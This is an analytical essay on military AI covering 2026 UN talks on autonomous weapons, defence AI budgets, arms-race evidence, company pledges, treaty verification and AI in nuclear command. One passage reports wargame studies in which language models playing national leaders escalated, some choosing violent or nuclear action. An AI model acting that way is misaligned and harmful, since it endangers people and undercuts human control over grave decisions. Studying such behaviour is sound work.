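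Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, and someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Friday's new draft used the term "framework protocol", which Løvold says nobody seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

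States gave an expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent. JURIST cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

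Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but the chair of the Geneva expert talks had said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed (ThePrint). No state gave up any legal right in Geneva, and none will before 2028 unless a group of states makes a treaty elsewhere.

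### Budgets that count different things

No government publishes a complete figure for military AI spending. The available figures measure different things, so adding or ranking them would be a mistake.

| Country | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States, fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion requested | Projects the Pentagon labelled as AI |
| United States, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion requested | Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, and software for them |
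| United States, fiscal 2027 | About $54.6 billion requested | One office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| China | $1.6–2.7 billion a year | Estimate of AI equipment purchases, from 2020 contracts |
| Ukraine, 2025 | About $2.6 billion planned | 4.5 million small attack drones |
| Russia, 2024 | No usable total | The government reported more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds |
| European Union | About €1 billion a year | The European Defence Fund, for military research of every kind |
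| Britain | More than £1 billion | A network linking sensors and weapons, due in 2027 |

The three American figures for military AI spending rise thirtyfold in two years, mostly because what is counted changed. The $13.4 billion for 2026 was the first request with its own heading for autonomy, and about 70 per cent of it was for aircraft, some of which people fly by remote control. Earlier budgets already included many of these drones under the names of particular programmes. Software that works across different vehicles accounted for only about $1.2 billion of the 2026 request.

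The 2027 request looks more like a surge. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones that can operate together, had only about $226 million in 2026. Its 2027 request equals almost 4 per cent of the Pentagon's proposed budget and about an eighth of the proposed increase. But almost all of the money is in the reconciliation request, so Congress may never approve it.

The Chinese estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined 343 public contracts for AI equipment. It would put AI at less than 1 per cent of China's military spending. But the contracts date from 2020, before the recent advances in AI, and the records leave out secret purchases and much of the research. The true figure is almost certainly higher, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say by how much.

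Russia's secret budget provides even less information. Counting drones helps, though most of them carry little or no AI. The same is true in Ukraine, where planned drone spending of $2.6 billion works out at less than $600 per drone and about 3 per cent of total military spending. A pilot steers most of these small drones to the target through a camera. The Associated Press, in a report from Geneva published by ABC News, noted activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, but said they had not been widely rolled out. ICRC's June advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, instead describes such weapons as "spreading fast". Both accounts could be right if the number is growing quickly from a low base, or if they distinguish guided from autonomous weapons differently.

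European spending figures are scattered among national budgets. The European Defence Fund pays for AI research along with work on ships, armour and much else, and governments buy drones mostly with their own money.

### Why AI has no budget line of its own

AI is usually a component of something else. When an air force buys a missile with image-recognition software, the budget records the purchase as a missile. The same problem arises with the American project to connect sensors and weapons across all the armed services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the project's three parts as sensing, making sense and acting, with AI used mainly in making sense, where it sorts incoming information for commanders. Separating the cost of AI from the cost of the radios, satellites and computers around it would involve a lot of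 guesswork. In 2025, US government auditors recommended a framework for guiding investment in the project and measuring its progress.

Different methods can produce very different totals for the same country and year. The Pentagon asked for less than $1 billion for AI in fiscal 2020. An outside estimate for that year, which included AI-related research wherever it appeared in the budget, was about $5 billion.

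A larger problem is that most of the investment is private and civilian. Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 30 times the Pentagon's 2026 budget request for autonomy. None of it counts as military spending, but armed forces can use the resulting models, often for just a subscription fee.

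Private investors also fund weapons before any government orders them. In June 2025 the American drone maker Anduril raised $2.5 billion, and Helsing, a German company that makes AI software and attack drones, raised €600 million. This money shows up in a defence budget only if a government later buys the product, so a country's military AI could improve a great deal while its recorded spending stayed flat.

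### The evidence that rivals are responding

Rising budgets on both sides amount to an arms race only if each side is responding to the other. Officials talk as if they are in one. The Pentagon justified its first AI strategy, in 2018, partly by pointing to Chinese and Russian investment. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because each wanted responsible limits but feared restricting itself more than its adversaries did. In August 2026, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross declared that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The UN resolution of November 2025 referred more cautiously to "the risk of an emerging arms race" (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).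 Defence ministries want budgets and campaigners want a treaty, so both have reasons to describe a race. Their statements don't prove that there is one, but they do show that the belief is common, and governments act on it.

Military programmes are better evidence of an arms race than statements about AI. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. Because the plan had a named rival, a deadline and about $1 billion over two budgets, it came closer to meeting the definition of an arms race than most statements do. However, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of the systems by the deadline.

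The reason Hicks gave for Replicator was China's ships and missiles, so the program would have made sense even if China had no military AI. It is evidence of an arms race between the United States and China in which AI is one of the means, but not of a race in AI itself. China has since paraded several types of uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones. These resemble American projects, but engineers in both countries may simply have found similar solutions.

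Russia and Ukraine react to each other much faster and more visibly. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. Russia announced one that December and formed it the following year. Each side jams the radio signals that drones depend on, and both have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with software that can steer a drone over its last few hundred metres after the pilot loses contact. This is a clear case of action and reaction, because one side's jamming creates the other's need for autonomy. But the same thing happens in any long war, and most of this spending would presumably fall if the fighting stopped.

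Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars speed up military AI competition among the great powers by serving as testing grounds. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already sharing battlefield knowledge, and they consider arms-race dynamics "already observable". The testing-ground argument is persuasive, since nearly every army has studied the war in Ukraine. But it also suggests an explanation other than an arms race, because Poland, Taiwan and the United States may all be buying drones in response to that war rather than to their rivals' purchases. Kempkey and colleagues leave open whether the competition makes a great-power war more likely, because that depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

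### Paul Scharre and the case for ordinary adoption

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who helped draft the original version of Directive 3000.09, argued in 2021 that the AI arms race does not exist. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. Armies in the early twentieth century bought lorries because they were better than horses, and would have done so even without an enemy. He also pointed out that an arms race requires unusually fast growth in spending, whereas AI research took up only about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget by the estimate he used.

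Much military AI fits this description. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a website that offers Google's Gemini model to its roughly three million staff, mostly for work such as drafting and research. A few months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their chatbots to US government agencies for $1. Civilian departments with no rivals abroad adopted the technology at about the same time as the armed forces, as one would expect if AI had simply become more useful.

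The timing of military interest supports the same conclusion. Many governments became much more interested in AI after 2012, when a method called deep learning began to produce rapid improvements, and again after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Those advances came from universities and companies, and they were a common cause of military interest across countries. Older arms-control cases seldom had a common cause of this kind, because battleships and intercontinental missiles had no civilian market.

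Scharre's main point holds up better than his figures. If Congress approved the 2027 request, a single office for autonomous warfare would receive more than five times the share of the defence budget that he considered too small to be a race. Growth from $226 million to $54.6 billion in a year would be unusually fast. He might fairly reply that drones are not the same thing as AI, but an arms race in drones could still be under way within the broader spread of a general-purpose technology. States can also compete over a technology that is useful to everyone, as they did when they used engines to build more tanks and bombers.

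He worried that even without an arms race, each side would cut short its testing or hand more decisions to machines for fear of being slower. That could happen without any rise in spending, and rushing to field an untested system might even save money in the short run.

People disagree about whether there is a military AI race partly because they count different things. For armed drones, there is good evidence that rivals in one war responded to each other and reasonable evidence that the United States is responding to China. For translation, maintenance, paperwork and much intelligence work, usefulness explains the adoption of AI better than rivalry does. A stronger test would compare how quickly armed forces and civilian ministries in the same country adopt similar software. If the armed forces moved much faster, especially after news of a rival's purchase, rivalry would be the better explanation.

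### Google's pledge and the Pentagon's contracts

Companies' promises offer a small test of whether removing a limit leads to spending. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google then let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise on 4 February 2025, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. On 14 July the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Google, Anthropic and xAI, on the same terms it had given OpenAI a month before.

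Google dropped its limit in February and received its contract five months later, the order that the treaty argument predicts. But its competitors received contracts of the same size without making any change that February. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Fujimoto and Benz cite several partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors from that year. The Pentagon wanted advanced AI from several suppliers and would very probably have bought it without Google.

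The old promise might not have prevented Google from taking the contract, which covered AI for national-security tasks in general rather than a particular weapon. The company had won a share of a large military cloud-computing contract in 2022, while the promise was still in force. The promise had not stopped Maven either. Other firms took over the work, and by 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's contract for it had reached about $1.3 billion.

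The sums are also small. Four contracts have a combined maximum value of $800 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of American military spending in 2025, and actual payments may be lower.

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 called for contracts that permit any lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. At the end of February, Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a move Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract contained similar restrictions, but critics doubted they would be as binding.

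One company's pledge can thus determine who does the work, and perhaps on what terms, but it has little effect on how much a government spends when competitors are ready to take the work. An arms-control treaty between rivals restricts the buyer instead. If the United States had promised China not to acquire a certain kind of autonomous weapon, switching suppliers would not have released it from that promise.

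## Does the loss of older treaties speed up military AI, and could AI be limited by treaty?

The loss of arms-control treaties has probably done little so far to speed up military AI. Missile defence is the clearest connection, because the American exit from the ABM Treaty made a national shield legal, and such a shield would have to run largely automatically. The other proposed links rest mainly on inference. A treaty limiting AI itself would be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot count software the way they count missiles, and the access they would need to a country's systems might compromise that country's security.

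### Shorter warning times

A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but one based in central Europe could reach Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Officials with so little time to judge whether an alarm is real have a strong reason to let computers check the sensor data and suggest a response. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles of this kind, so its end could increase demand for AI in warning and command systems.

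Official documents support only part of this argument. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting sensors and weapons has five lines of effort, one of which is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications. So the United States plans to connect its nuclear command system to a network that uses AI to sort information. But the strategy is meant to speed up decisions in every kind of fighting, and Fujimoto and Benz don't link it to the end of the INF Treaty.

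The Cold War offers a partial precedent. In 1985, while American Pershing II missiles were deployed in West Germany, the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. But Soviet engineers had started work on it in the 1970s, before NATO decided to deploy those missiles.

AI may also cause shorter decision times. Kempkey and colleagues list shrinking decision time among five factors that recur in their paths from small wars to catastrophe, and attribute it partly to autonomous weapons. If AI speeds up fighting and faster fighting creates demand for more AI, this cycle could continue whether or not any treaty ends.

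### Golden Dome

The case for a link is stronger for the Golden Dome missile shield, because the plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. These would try to hit an intercontinental missile while its engines are burning, which lasts only three to five minutes. People could set the rules in advance, but computers would have to detect the launch, track the missile and choose an interceptor.

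The total requested for Golden Dome gives little idea of how much would pay for AI, and much of the automation may not need machine learning. Patriot air-defence batteries could engage targets automatically in the 1980s using conventional programming. They also showed the risks of automation in 2003, when a Patriot system mistook a British Tornado for a missile and its crew shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen.

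The shield might also increase demand for AI indirectly. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome could fuel a new arms race. If Russia and China respond with more decoys and manoeuvring gliders, the American system will have more difficulty tracking targets, and better software is one way to solve that problem. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening.

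### Poseidon, satellites and diplomacy

The expiry of New START did not free Russia to build Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone, because the treaty limited ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and Poseidon is neither. If the treaty's limits had pushed Russia towards weapons they didn't cover, their end should weaken that incentive, since Russia can now add warheads to ordinary missiles. Putin linked Poseidon to the American exit from the ABM Treaty.

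It is also unclear how much AI Poseidon contains. Radio waves barely penetrate sea water, so a drone on a long voyage has to navigate by itself. Cruise missiles have done that for decades by following programmed routes, and there is no good public evidence that Poseidon does anything more sophisticated.

The loss of inspections also gives the United States more reason to use AI to analyse satellite images. Without inspectors, it relies more on satellites, which produce far more images than analysts can study. AI can pick out the few that show a new silo or an empty submarine berth. But the Pentagon was already using AI to analyse drone video under Project Maven in 2017, three years before New START inspections stopped. The need to monitor China's silos, which no treaty ever opened to American inspectors, would justify the investment on its own. AI also cannot replace the inspectors' warhead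 counts, because satellite images do not show how many warheads a missile carries.

Treaty exits might matter more by making an agreement on AI harder to reach. The diplomatic damage Schmidt found after such exits could make Russian or European governments less willing to negotiate with Washington. This damage should matter less for China, which was not a party to the American–Russian treaties.

### Why monitoring can prevent a deal

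Rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm, but such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring is the main obstacle. Each state needs to see enough of its rival's arming to catch cheating, but it will not accept inspections that would help the rival attack it.

Suppose inspectors must see 60 per cent of a state's forces to catch cheating in time, but the state becomes vulnerable once they have seen 40 per cent. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides, even if both want the limit. If inspectors need to see only 40 per cent and the state becomes vulnerable at 60 per cent, any level between the two works. Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's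 arming over two centuries.

A good measuring instrument can make a deal possible. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a device that measured the warheads' neutron emissions, which differed. The inspectors did not have to take the weapon apart or disrupt the missile base much.

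Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply similar reasoning to technology with both civilian and military uses. If the military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is built into many other military systems, a close look reveals more secrets. Technology with both properties is the hardest to limit, and much of AI appears to have both.

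| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors would have to see | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | The program itself, again after each update | How to jam or deceive the weapon |
| Small drones | Workshops, stocks and the software on each type | Supply lines and tactics |
| Large uncrewed aircraft and submarines | Numbers, partly visible from satellites | Little, unless they examine the software |
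| AI chips in data centres | Where the chips are and how many there are | Little from a count, much more from the programs running on them |

Software is the least promising item. An army could install a different version minutes after the inspectors left, and the inspectors could learn enough from the approved version to defeat it. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour. Researchers can partly explain how a neural network reaches its results, but not yet well enough to settle a dispute between governments.

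To get around this problem, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each weapon keep a sealed record of its attacks. A state accused of letting a machine choose a target could then use the record to show that a person had chosen it. This would reveal less than opening the software to inspection. The scheme would be hard to apply to small drones, though, because soldiers assemble many of them from commercial parts and few survive their missions.

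Large uncrewed aircraft and submarines are easier to limit because they resemble the bombers and missile submarines that earlier treaties counted. Capping their numbers would save money and might slow competition between the United States and China. A cap would not limit their autonomy, since a remotely piloted aircraft and one that selects its own targets can look identical.

Coe and Vaynman's argument does not rule out every deal, because governments sometimes accept agreements with little or no monitoring. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, although the Soviet Union's huge secret programme after joining shows the risk of cheating. In a book published in 2026, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. States that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to add lightly monitored deals as a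 hedge, while those that expect deception take a risk on intensive verification. Lightly monitored deals seem more likely for AI, since Washington and Beijing have so far dealt with it through statements and talks.

### Proposals for checking limits on AI

Most of the recent verification proposals concern the computing hardware used to build and run the largest AI models. These models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house the chips use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

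In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described six ways to verify that states are complying with such agreements. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three depend on people, for instance through protection for whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several largely independent checks. The RAND team cautioned that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

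Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from advanced AI, went further the same year and drafted an international agreement. It would cap the computing power used to train models and would place most advanced chips in facilities that other states could monitor. It would also reach far into civilian industry, so governments would probably sign it only if they feared AI much more than they do now.

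Neither proposal would do much to limit battlefield weapons. The software that steers a drone towards a tank can run on a small, cheap chip, and training it may need only a tiny fraction of the computing power a large model requires. Hardware limits are better suited to the most capable general models, which armed forces increasingly use for planning and intelligence. Even for those models, a cap would become less effective over time as programmers learned to get the same performance from fewer chips.

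The speed of AI development is another obstacle to a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that negotiators may end up limiting something already obsolete. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and favour confidence-building measures, in which states share information and cooperate without accepting limits. Such measures would provide less control than a treaty, but states would be more likely to agree to them.

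Sceptics doubt better instruments would help. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and complains that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a democracy with a free press and independent companies would find it harder to cheat secretly than China or Russia. It is less persuasive where both sides fear the same accident, such as a false alarm leading to a nuclear launch.

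Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, would replace agreement with threats. States would sabotage any rival's attempt to achieve AI dominance. Fujimoto and Benz call it the AI counterpart of nuclear deterrence. States would still need to know what their rivals were doing, and a state that mistook an ordinary project for a bid for dominance could start the conflict it wanted to prevent.

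### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Arms-control supporters usually favour transparency to counter worst-case planning, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that knowledge can also make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its skill minus *s*. The fastest team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

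Suppose two teams have full enmity and team A's skill is 0.3 higher than team B's. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B would overtake it by choosing a level below 0.2, because B prefers even a slim chance of success to letting A win. A therefore chooses 0.3, the highest level at which B cannot get ahead even by taking no precautions. The risk of disaster is then 70 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity in this example would cut the risk to 40 per cent.

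The next table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, depending on what they know. Each team's skill is random, with every value in the range equally likely.

| What each team knows | Full enmity, skill from 0 to 2 | Half enmity, skill from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. The risk rises with the number of competitors. In the first case, it would be 60 per cent for five teams that know nothing and zero for two.

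In the first column, the danger rises as the teams learn more, as the paper's summary says. But in the second column, teams that already know their own skill become safer when they learn their rival's. The second column is more relevant to governments, which usually have some idea of their own progress. The model therefore doesn't show that sharing information always helps or always hurts.

The model also leaves out the main purpose of inspections. Its teams cannot agree on a minimum level of safety, so they can use information about each other only to judge how close the race is. If inspectors could confirm that both sides had tested their systems properly, neither would have to cut precautions for fear that the other was cutting them. A treaty might therefore work better if it checked how carefully states test their AI rather than revealing how capable it is. Checking the testing would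 also expose fewer secrets.

The model fits a race for one decisive prize but poorly fits the competition in drones, because armies keep improving their drones and none wins permanently by being first.

### AI in nuclear command

Governments have come closest to agreement on keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, partly out of concern about how AI would behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments from 2024 in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Both studies used models that are now outdated, and software that classifies radar signals works quite differently from a language model playing a national leader.

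China's position has depended on the setting. In September 2024 it declined to sign the Seoul summit's declaration that people should make the key decisions on nuclear use, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later, Xi Jinping accepted much the same principle in a meeting with Joe Biden. In September 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

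Expectations rose again before the three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that American, Russian and Chinese officials had spent weeks discussing a possible commitment to control AI in nuclear arsenals. One source called the subject safe but well worn, and said agreement on it would be easy to reach. Russia, the most reluctant of the three, had joined general discussions of the risks but avoided promises that would restrict its armed forces, and had not openly backed the American and Chinese position on human control.

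The three leaders did not announce any such commitment, and the full text of their declaration from Xinhua does not mention AI. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China included (Kommersant).

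Trump and Xi may have agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders wanted this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", but then saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version might not cover a drone choosing a target, which the first would.

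Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi was similarly disappointing. The South China Morning Post had reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear control, but the meeting led only to talks, and Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) saw no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

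Even a clear promise to keep humans involved might change little. Neither country is known to want a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, so the promise would probably not restrict either one. Both could also still use AI in warning systems and decision aids, where shorter flight times create the most pressure. A country could keep the promise by giving an official a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation, even if that left no time to question it.
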